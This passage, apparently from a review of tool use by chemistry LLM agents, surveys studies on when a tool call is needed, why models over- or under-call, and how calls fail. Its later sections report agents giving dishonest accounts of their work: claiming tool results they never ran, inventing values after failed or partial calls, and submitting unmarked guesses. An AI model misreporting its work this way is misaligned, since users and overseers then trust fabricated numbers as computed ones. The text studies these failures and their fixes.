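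Language models can also beat conventional predictors when there is little data to train on. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models predicted a property of a new molecule from 30 to 1,000 examples in the prompt, and compared them with conventional predictors trained on the same examples. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional predictor on all four datasets. On lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for oil over water, its error was 0.60, compared with 1.17 for TabPFN, a strong general-purpose predictor. The margins shrank as the number of examples grew. The language models had examples to work from, so they weren't relying only on their own knowledge, but the result suggests that an agent shouldn't automatically prefer a specialised predictor trained on a few dozen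 measurements.

### The expected-error rule

Lee and colleagues propose that an agent should call a database tool when the tool's expected error is smaller than the model's:

$$E\,|V_{\text{tool}} - V_{\text{true}}| < E\,|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{true}}|$$

They would estimate the two sides from three things: whether the database covers the material with a good functional, how far that functional's past results for the property have been from experiment, and how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. They were still developing this mechanism and report no test of it. Before the call, the rule has to predict whether the model needs the tool and how much the tool will help, both of which researchers can measure afterwards.

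AGAPI's results show that the choice should depend on how familiar the material is as well as on the property. Going by the five averages alone, the agent should call the database for bulk modulus and dielectric constant and skip it for the other three properties. An agent that followed this rule would skip the tool for the band gap of a defective crystal and would probably give the textbook value for the defect-free host.

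The team tested whether the number of publications that mention a material indicates how familiar the model is with it. This analysis is weak evidence about the model's memory because it used the agent's error with tools, which for band gaps is just the database's error. Also, 50 of the 54 materials had at least 1,000 mentions.

A cruder version of the rule seems workable when it is obvious what is familiar and what isn't. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sets up engineering simulations and can look up material properties in a structured store of facts. For steel or copper, it succeeded as often from memory as with the store. For novel materials, it invented properties without the store and scored 0.59 for physical correctness, compared with 0.999 when it could consult the store selectively. The paper therefore proposes a router that skips the lookup when the task already states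 the parameters.

The closest direct test of choosing between a predictor and other sources comes from outside chemistry. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B sort research papers into 40 subjects. The agent could call a neural network trained on the citation links between papers, and the prompt told it to consult its tools. The agent's final answers matched the network's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although looking up the subjects of linked papers or judging from the text alone was sometimes better.

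The agent got 48.1% of the papers right. Picking the best source for every paper would have given 65.6%, but that requires knowing the answers. Wang and Vemuri tried a simple rule that used the linked papers when most of them shared a subject. The rule helped a lot on some papers but hurt on others, and scored 47.5% overall. The best method they found used signals such as the network's confidence and the agreement among linked papers. It reached 53.7%, about a third of the possible gain. They suspect the signals contain too little information for any rule to do much better.

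### Can either error be known beforehand?

A tool's error is easier to estimate than the model's, because developers can test the tool before they give it to an agent. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) include the average error of each prediction model in its tool description. For predicted band gaps, the average error is 0.17 eV, or 0.08 eV when an additional calculation is available. In one run, their Claude Opus 5.5 agent predicted a gap of 1.63 eV for a little-studied compound, Sr₂ZnP₂. The team later calculated 1.50 eV, which is within the stated error.

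These figures compare the predictor with DFT calculations, not with experiment, so a predictor that reproduced MBJ perfectly would have zero error and still inherit all of MBJ's bias. The agent also has a tool that reports how far computed energies are from measured ones for a given class of compound, which is much closer to what the rule requires. AGAPI's results support measuring error by class, since its band-gap error was above 1 eV for oxides and halides but only 0.33 eV for chalcogenides (compounds of sulfur and related elements).

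Pires and colleagues did not run their agent without the error figures, so it isn't clear how much the figures changed its decisions. Simpler labels have had little effect on smaller models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false answers in web search results and told six models to consider a reliability label on each result. The models adopted the false answers 75.4% of the time with no label, 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low".

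The model's own error is harder to estimate. Busch and colleagues prompted seven models to give an uncertainty with each prediction, then checked whether larger uncertainties went with larger errors. On the three datasets that the models had not memorised, the rank correlation between the two (1 would be a perfect ranking) was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46. This is weak, though about as good as for the uncertainties from conventional predictors. The rule also needs the size of the model's error, in the same units as the tool's, and the study did not assess whether the stated sizes were accurate.

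A fourth dataset, of solubilities, gave a more encouraging result. Most of the models had partly memorised it, and they stated smaller uncertainties for the values they could recall. This could be useful, because remembered values are the ones for which skipping a tool might help.

Lee and colleagues suggest asking the model several times and checking whether its answers agree, but the model can repeat the same wrong answer. This could happen with the defective crystals, where it kept giving values near the host's textbook band gap.

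### Following a wrong tool and overriding a right one

In controlled tests outside chemistry, models often accept a tool's false result even when they can find the right answer without it. Yang and colleagues also altered the results of a code interpreter on arithmetic problems. GPT-OSS-20B, the model in AGAPI, solved 85.2% of the problems without the interpreter. On those problems, it still adopted the false result 55.5% of the time, compared with an average of 33.5% across 14 models. Given altered search results, the newer and larger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up between 33% and 40% of the answers they had got right without searching.

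*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions and grouped the cases by whether the model's memory and the tool were right or wrong. The models followed the tool 86% to 93% of the time when only the tool was right, but kept their own answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time when only their memory was right. A fixed preference for tools explains both results better than any judgment about which source to trust.

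In some published chemistry examples, an agent was wrong to override a tool. Liu and colleagues describe one from the Crucible Bench runs, in which an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a compound from its spectra. A tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a structure with the right formula second. A program can compute a formula exactly, so the agent had no good reason to prefer its own sense of what was plausible.

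A model's general expectations can also outweigh evidence in the question. In the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the catalyst in a reaction, dismissed this as speculative and predicted an 80% yield. The measured yield was 0.5%. Across all 14 models, only one of 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20% came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield.

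General-purpose agents also write structures themselves even when they have tools for reading them. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) replayed the work of Claude Code and Codex on 424 graphics from chemistry papers. Each agent copied fewer than 60% of the reactants and products in its output from a tool result. The agents had written or edited between 71% and 80% of the incorrect molecules themselves. Some of these may have been hard cases in which the tools had already failed, so copying more tool results would not necessarily have fixed them all.

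### What a silent override costs

If AGAPI looked up MgB₂ and then answered 39 K, the log would contain a successful database call followed by a number that isn't in the database. A reader would probably assume that 39 K was the DFT value. The retrieved 32.7 K is less accurate, but readers can trace it to a particular type of calculation with known settings, which another researcher can repeat or correct. The review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) calls for versioned tools and recorded parameters for this reason.

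Mixing sources can also spoil a comparison. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a new compound might superconduct at a higher temperature than MgB₂. If the calculations underestimate both temperatures by a similar amount, they may still rank the two compounds correctly. If the agent replaces only the value for MgB₂ with a measured one, the new compound will look worse than it is.

Models rarely mention such conflicts on their own. Varlamov and colleagues had annotators check 120 answers in which the tool's value was wrong, and none mentioned the disagreement. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user. AGAPI did somewhat better when the false claim came from the user. Lee and colleagues wrote 20 prompts with a false premise, such as silicon having a band gap of 5 eV, and a keyword check found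 that the agent pointed out the problem in 10.

A database also lets a model report that no value exists. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B about 30 materials that are not in JARVIS-DFT, many of them chemically implausible. The model invented a value for eight of them without tools and for one with tools. Another nine answers without tools and 12 with tools were too vague to classify.

An agent can override a source openly. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, let their agent overrule a literature entry or one of its own procedural rules on three conditions. It must state what it is overruling and why, base the decision on something a reader can check in the calculation's output, and record the decision as an override, not as established practice. They did not test these conditions separately, so there is no evidence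 yet on whether they make the answers more accurate. For MgB₂, an agent working this way would report the calculated critical temperature of 32.7 K, add that it recalls a measured value of about 39 K, and look for a source before using the higher figure.

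## How is it measured whether a call was needed, and do models judge it well?

AGAPI's errors are averaged over a whole property, which can hide what happens on single questions. If tools raise an agent's accuracy on 100 questions from 55% to 92%, they may have fixed 37 answers and spoiled none, or fixed 40 and spoiled three. To tell whether a particular call was worth making, researchers have to compare answers to the same question with and without the tool.

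Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a general method on this comparison in *To Call or Not to Call*. They gave a model each question three times, once without a tool, once with a required tool call, and once with the choice left to the model. Comparing the first two runs shows how a call changes the answer, and the third shows whether the model called the tool when it would help.

### Need, utility and affordability

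Let $s_{NT}(x)$ be the model's score on question $x$ without the tool and $s_{AT}(x)$ its score with the tool, both between 0 and 1. The model needs the tool if its unaided score falls below some threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable answer:

$$N(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } s_{NT}(x) < \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The tool's utility is the difference it makes to the score, which can be negative:

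$$\Delta(x) = s_{AT}(x) - s_{NT}(x)$$

No score can exceed 1, so the utility can't exceed $1 - s_{NT}(x)$. Wu and colleagues write that need limits utility, where need is how far the model falls short of a perfect score on its own, rather than the yes-or-no label. If 85% of what a model writes about a compound is already correct, even a perfect tool can add only 0.15. A model with high need can still gain nothing from a tool if the tool returns a wrong value or the model misuses a correct one.

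Need depends on the model and the question. Utility also depends on the tool, which makes it harder to predict.

Affordability is whether the gain justifies the cost of the call. If the budget allows $K$ calls, the best plan spends them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive utility. Calling that set $S_K$, the total gain is

$$\text{Gain}_K = \sum_{x \in S_K} \Delta(x)$$

### An invented chemistry example

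Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about molecules, each marked right or wrong. These numbers are made up to show how the method works.

| Outcome | Questions | Needs the tool? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 52 | No | 0 |
| Right only with the tool | 40 | Yes | +1 |
| Right only without it | 3 | No | −1 |
| Wrong either way | 5 | Yes | 0 |

Without tools, the agent scores 52 + 3 = 55. If it always calls the tool, it scores 52 + 40 = 92. The best possible score is 95, which requires calling the tool on the 40 questions where it helps and not calling it on the three where it hurts.

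Suppose the agent chooses for itself and calls a tool on 70 questions, including 34 of the 40 where a call helps and one of the three where it hurts. It scores 52 + 34 + 2 = 88, losing six points by skipping useful calls and one by making a harmful call. The other 35 calls add to the bill without changing the score. The agent does much better than it would without tools, but worse than if it had called every time.

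With a budget of 20 calls, the best plan scores 55 + 20 = 75. If the agent instead uses the budget on the first 20 questions where it chooses to call a tool, and its useful calls are spread evenly, it gains about nine points and scores about 64.

### Why the optimum may be out of reach

The score of 95 is an upper bound, calculated with knowledge of how both runs turned out. An agent has to decide before it sees either answer, so it may not be able to reach that score. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the same point about choosing between several models. Even if one of them has the right answer to a question, that doesn't show that any rule could have picked that model in advance.

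Chance also inflates the bound. If a model gets questions right half the time with or without the tool, the tool is useless. But if each condition is run once, at least one of the two answers will be right 75% of the time. The "optimum" is then 0.75, compared with 0.50 for either policy, and the difference is due entirely to chance.

Using the same runs to choose the best option and to score it can greatly overstate its benefit. On 240 geometry problems, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compared picking the best of several models for each problem with using the best single model for all of them. At one setting the measured gap was 0.113, but sampling noise alone would have produced a gap of 0.096 on average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which studied how many attempts a small model should make at hard science problems, estimated that its optimum was 4 to 5 points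 too high because it used the same samples for choosing and scoring. The remedy is to run each condition several times, pick the better option using some of the runs, and score it on the others.

### Results with web search and a calculator

In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, seven models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct. The table shows five of the models. The number in parentheses is the percentage of questions on which the model called the search tool.

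| Model | No tool | Always tool | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

None of the seven models scored higher when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. Mistral 24B never searched, which lowered its score by 0.13. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the optimum requires but scored no higher than it did without search, so it must have searched on the wrong questions. Some of its gap to the optimum is probably due to chance, because GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling while the open models always took the most likely next token.

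Searching also damaged answers that were already good. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 entities with at least 90% accuracy from its own knowledge, but 48 of those descriptions dropped below that level when it had to search. For example, it correctly described "Sky Blue" as a colour from its own knowledge. After a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it described the club instead, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58. Search improved 154 of the descriptions for the 350 entities where the model did need help.

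In a repeat with a different search engine, search would have improved 173 of the 500 descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B searched for 79 of these, and also for 65 others where searching made no difference or made the answer worse.

Always calling isn't a safe default for every tool. On short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search and 0.57 when it had to search. Searching only when it helped would have scored 0.76, so search must have fixed about 11% of the answers and spoiled about 19%. The harm may partly come from the 512-token limit Wu and colleagues set on each output, which leaves little room to sort through search results.

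The calculator greatly improved accuracy on pure arithmetic. When models were asked to square numbers of up to 40 digits, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 0.11 to 1.00 and GPT-5.5's from 0.81 to 1.00. Both models called it almost every time. Results were different for word problems with large numbers, because the model also has to work out what to calculate. Requiring the calculator on these problems lowered accuracy from 0.62 to 0.57 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.52 to 0.28 for Mistral 24B. Llama-3.2-3B, which often failed to use the calculator properly, dropped from 0.18 to 0.02.

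Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could keep to a search budget by telling them what each search cost and how many searches they had left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over budget, and they often didn't start with the searches that would have helped most.

### Predicting need from a model's internal states

As a language model reads a question, each layer computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from these whether the model would need the tool. This requires access to the model's internals, so they could do it for the six open models but not for GPT-5.5.

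On the entity task, letting the classifier decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral 24B's from 0.70 to 0.79. Both models had been searching too little, and the classifier made them search on more than 70% of questions. The other four models' scores changed by only 0.01, up or down. Always searching scored the same as the classifier for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.04 higher for Mistral. The classifier's benefit over always searching was therefore mostly that it made fewer calls, and it remained far from the hindsight optimum.

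The classifier's advantage was clearer when calls were limited. With searches allowed on 40% of the questions, it raised Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because it could rank all the questions before choosing which ones to search, whereas the model's own calls were counted in the order it made them until they reached the limit.

The approach fails when a model needs help with a question but calling the tool doesn't improve its answer. On the word problems, Mistral 24B scored 0.51 when it chose for itself and 0.43 when the classifier chose. The classifier may well have found questions that Mistral would get wrong, but Mistral used the calculator badly, so sending those questions to it lowered the score. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict utility directly, but the gains were smaller and less consistent, and giving the classifier the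 tool's description didn't reliably help. In a separate test with 18 kinds of task, a similar classifier in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%.

### Recognising the need and acting on it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used four small models to investigate why a model doesn't act on a need for tools that a classifier can detect in its hidden states. They counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once in ten attempts without tools, a stricter definition than Wu and colleagues used. Each model then answered every question once with a tool available, either a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems or a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

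| Model and test | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 8.4% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 60.5% |
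| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 12.6% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 12.0% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 7.1% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% |

The two middle columns show the mistakes, which together make up 27% to 54% of the questions. Qwen3-8B mostly over-called on arithmetic and mostly under-called on TruthfulQA, while Qwen3-4B did the opposite. So neither model consistently uses tools too much or too little.

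The table also shows that the need for a tool had little effect on whether a model called it. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the arithmetic problems where it needed help and on 31% of those where it didn't. Qwen3-8B did better, calling it on 76% and 45%, respectively.

This definition of need ignores utility, so it counts an unneeded calculator call as a mistake even when the call returns the right number and doesn't harm the answer. The share of questions that need a tool also depends on how many times the model has to answer each one correctly. For arithmetic, that share averaged 26% with five attempts and 35% with fifteen.

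To find out where the choice goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained one simple classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but the need classifier was weaker on TruthfulQA. In each model, the two classifiers relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the last layers, just before the model writes its first word. The team then traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most mistakes, the need classifier was right and the model did the opposite. Mistakes also occurred on questions where the classifier made high-confidence predictions.

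Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", but it's debatable how much the model knows. Longer sums are usually harder, so a classifier could predict whether a call is needed on arithmetic largely from the expression's length. They acknowledge that their evidence about this first stage is only correlational. Their evidence about the second stage is stronger, because shifting the hidden states along the pattern associated with calling reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken choices.

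They also let the need classifier control the model, forcing a call when it predicted one was needed and blocking calls otherwise. On new questions, this cut Qwen3-8B's mistakes from 42% to 9% on arithmetic and from 30% to 20% on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes fell from 38% to 15% and from 29% to 16%. They don't report how many more final answers were right.

Asking the model is much less effective. When Cheng and colleagues had each model state, before answering, whether it needed a tool, the replies had little to do with actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed whether the models called a tool on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models' statements about whether they needed help depended on how the question was phrased.

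Models are much better at judging a result they have already received, but they often fail to act on that judgment too. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only unrelated paragraphs. When asked about each result on a separate copy of the conversation, the models called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but they mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions.

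The same happened with Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly capable model, which reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer all 284, it got 114 right. So they had the surrounding program end the search after five useless results in a row, which raised Haiku's average success across several patterns of tool failure from 0.50 to 0.60. Here the recognition comes from the model's own words, so the objection about the length of the sum doesn't apply. But deciding to stop a failing search is different from deciding whether to make the first call.

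### Why models over-call

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of unnecessary calls. They gave 16 models grade-school maths problems and a Python interpreter. They classed a problem as simple for a model if the model solved it without the interpreter in at least four of eight attempts, and as complex otherwise.

The models called the interpreter about as often on simple problems as on complex ones. The six models run through companies' APIs averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. Having the interpreter lowered these six models' accuracy on simple problems from 93% to 86% and raised it on complex ones from 16% to 46%.

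Those averages need some caution. By the paper's figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only about 36% of these grade-school problems without the interpreter, which is implausibly low and suggests a fault in the answer format or the marking. GPT-5.2's results look more normal, but its accuracy on simple problems still fell from 99.3% to 95.0% when it had the interpreter. It made only one call per ten simple problems, so either nearly half of those calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, or some of the errors came from having the tool available, even when the model didn't call it.

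Zeng and colleagues tested two explanations, the first being that models misjudge what they know. To test this, the team had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When it had tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved over 90% of the time without them, and often made none on problems it almost never solved without them. The team then took pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and trained models to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for ReTool-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to use Python, while accuracy rose by 1% and 3%, respectively.

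This shows that many of the calls were unnecessary, but not that the model made them because it misjudged its own knowledge. The training rewarded fewer calls directly, so it could have reduced them without changing that judgment. If Cheng and colleagues are right, a model could have a usable internal signal and still call tools by habit, and its behaviour would look the same as if it had misjudged its knowledge.

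The second explanation is about training. Developers often teach models to use tools by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary call costs nothing. Zeng and colleagues express the decision as an inequality, which resembles AGAPI's expected-error rule with the cost of the call added. The model should call when

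$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{no tool}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a right answer, $C$ is the cost of each route, and $\lambda$ is the weight training gives to cost. When $\lambda$ is zero, any increase in the chance of being right justifies a call. Giving cost no weight can explain redundant calls but not harmful ones, since a model that estimated its chances correctly would still skip a call that made it less likely to be right.

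The experiment on this second cause is more convincing because the team changed the reward and observed the effect. When rewarded only for correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem during training. The team then continued training with a reward that favoured the correct solutions with the fewest calls and deducted 0.05 for each call in the others. In the final tests, the model averaged 1.7 calls instead of 5.1 and was about one point less accurate. A 32-billion-parameter model cut its calls by roughly 60% and became slightly more accurate.

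The prompt can also make an agent call tools by default. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on coding tasks and removed parts of the prompt one at a time. The template that shows the model how to write a call had the largest effect. With only that template, the model was almost certain to begin its reply with a call, and without it, the model almost never did. The study didn't check whether the model needed the tool, but need can have little effect on the choice when the default is this strong.

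Under-calling has had less attention. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested whether agents discover useful tools. It found that small models tried the tools because they had to and large ones tried them as a precaution, but models of middling ability often gave up looking for a tool, attempted the task unaided and failed. The paper suggests overconfidence as the reason, based on transcripts and call counts, but it didn't test this by changing the models' confidence.

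### What should carry over to chemistry

These studies tested web search, calculators, Python and coding tools, but no chemistry tools. Most of the detailed work on how models choose whether to use a tool was done on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The method of measurement should carry over completely, because it needs only a set of questions, a way to mark the answers, and a program that can switch the tools off or require a call. The limit on utility also holds for any tool. In tests by Runcie and colleagues, o3-mini in its best setting counted carbon atoms correctly 92% of the time, so RDKit could add at most eight percentage points there.

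The calculator results probably apply to exact chemistry tools too. Calling RDKit unnecessarily takes a little extra time but rarely harms an answer, so an agent can call it every time it needs to count atoms or rings. The exception would be a model that miscopies the SMILES string, much as Llama-3.2-3B mishandled the calculator.

The rates of over-calling and under-calling probably won't carry over to chemistry, because they reversed between arithmetic and factual questions within the same model, and chemistry has both kinds. Counting the rings in a SMILES string is more like arithmetic, while recalling a melting point is more like a factual question. I expect the need for a tool to be easier to predict for ring counting, because a long, heavily branched string looks difficult. The name of an obscure compound is a weaker sign of difficulty, although a model may still have some internal signal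 that the compound is unfamiliar.

The causes of over-calling probably apply to chemistry agents too, since these agents usually run on general-purpose models and their prompts contain similar templates. The strength of the effects in current models is an open question.

Need is least useful as a guide when the tool is a database or a learned predictor. GPT-OSS-20B's band gaps were off by about 0.35 eV from memory and by about 0.5 eV with AGAPI's database. If an acceptable answer had to be within 0.1 eV, many of those questions would count as needing a tool, and an agent that judged need perfectly would use the database for them, even though it made the average answer worse. For tools like these, developers have to measure utility separately for each kind of question.

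## What goes wrong when an agent skips the tool or ignores its result?

Comparing final answers with and without a tool shows whether the tool helped, but not why an agent with the tool still got a question wrong. The agent may never have called the tool, or the call may have failed. The agent also may not have read the result, or may have read it and given a different answer. These failures need different fixes, and researchers can often tell which one occurred from the agent's log, which records what the model wrote, which calls the program ran and what they returned.

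*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models skip a tool or ignore its result. Nineteen models answered 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that each required a tool. The tool returned an invented value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory would be wrong. Each model skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the questions. Most models called the tool but left its result out of the answer on less than 6% of questions, though Llama-3.1-70B did so on 11% and Llama-3.1-8B on 30%. Models rarely added invented details to the tool's result (2.4% or less).

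These questions each involved one tool call and no chemistry. A quantum-chemistry or synthesis task can take dozens of calls, so an agent has more chances to fail after the first one.

### Reporting a result without running the tool

An agent that skips its tool does more damage if it presents its answer as the tool's output, which researchers call fabricated tool use, than if it admits the skip or just answers. If an agent writes "RDKit counts ten heavy atoms" without running RDKit, the number may still be right, but the reader will trust it as a calculation when it is only the model's guess.

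In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models simulated calendar, weather and medical tools and measured how often they fabricated results or actions. A run counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer reported a tool's result or claimed an action, such as booking an appointment. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 11% for GPT-4.1-mini, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because this rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

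Much of this comes from the program around the model. Gurram used a plain-text loop, like the one in the heavy-atom example. There, the same failure would go like this:

1. The model writes CALL heavy_atom_count().
2. Instead of stopping for the result, it keeps writing and adds a final answer of 10.
3. The program looks for a final answer first, finds one and ends the run.
4. RDKit never runs, and the user receives the number the model expected RDKit to return.

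The proprietary models made no successful request for data in 469 of the runs Gurram examined. In 462 of those, the model wrote the call and the final answer together. The program could have prevented this with a stop sequence, a setting that stops the model as soon as it writes specified text. Gurram also suggests using a native interface or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the program hasn't run. The study didn't test how much each change reduces fabrication, but Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with a native interface.

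The model still matters, because all 13 used the same program, yet GPT-4o ran a tool in all 50 of its runs and Gemini-2.0-Flash ran one in only 5% of its 200. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the fabrication. In a separate test of four OpenAI models on 80 tasks each, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

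This failure is easy to miss in a log because the model's text contains a valid tool call, and only the result is missing. People who see only the answer are unlikely to notice. Gurram had three annotators judge answers against a description of each task, and the majority accepted eight answers from agents that had run no tool. Automatic grading can do even worse. On a set of 306 tasks, a simple text-matching score marked 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers correct, but checking the same runs against the calls and their results gave 5.6%.

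### Covering over a failed call

Tools also fail after the program runs them. A server may be down, a calculation may run out of time, or a database may return only some of its rows. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) reports how four agents responded to such failures. The agents worked on 30 general tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and the team introduced nine kinds of fault.

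Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, DeepSeek-V4 ended with a confident wrong answer in 5.5% of its runs, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 each in about 19%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 26%. The kind of fault also made a large difference. When a tool returned incomplete data that looked normal, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 15% when the operating system denied access to a file. In 78% of the runs with denied access, the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

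In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only what the faulty tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, 20% with an empty result and 16% with an explicit refusal. The agents rarely questioned data that looked usable. When the tool returned incomplete or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

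In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split with simpler questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to look up one value, such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable one. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error. But when the tool reported success with the value blacked out, 45% of answers were dishonest, meaning that the model stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for not having one.

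An explicit error eliminated the problem here but not in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, which is a little surprising. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In a longer task, an agent that can't open a file may go on to use the wrong substitute, whereas Sethi and colleagues gave the model only one place to look.

Both teams told the agent to be honest about failures, with quite different results. Sethi and colleagues made the model write whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED before it answered. Across all eight types of failure, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17% to 14% overall but rose from 38% to 40% for incomplete data. An agent can't report missing rows it hasn't noticed, even if it can report a blacked-out value when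 it has to check for one.

Reasoning before acting seems to help agents notice problems with tool results. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%. They also added a monitor, which combined a stronger language model with code that checked the answer's numbers against the tool results. It reduced fabrication to 11% and raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 56%. But it helped much less when the data was incomplete, and 32% of those runs still ended in fabrication. If a tool returns only half the rows, their sum passes the check because it matches the returned data.

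In a broader test of seven models, *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the running environment in turn. Bad tool output was again the main cause of failure.

Liu and colleagues describe a run on Crucible Bench, the test of whole research tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to compute the energy difference between two conformers (different shapes of the same molecule). The agent planned eight calculations, but the tool rejected four because they would exceed the computing budget. The agent recognised that the remaining results weren't enough for its method. To make up for the missing results, it scaled a correction from the other conformer, and it submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value.

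On a similar task, MiMo-V2.6-Flash began with its most computationally demanding calculation and ran out of time before it obtained any energies. It then estimated the answer from general knowledge of chemical bonds and submitted +7.0 kcal/mol. The reference value was −4.8 kcal/mol, so even the sign was wrong.

Guessing made sense for the benchmark score because a missing answer gets zero. The submission was also a single number, with no place to mark it as an estimate. In real research, an agent that guessed without saying so would be passing off its guess as a quantum-chemical result.

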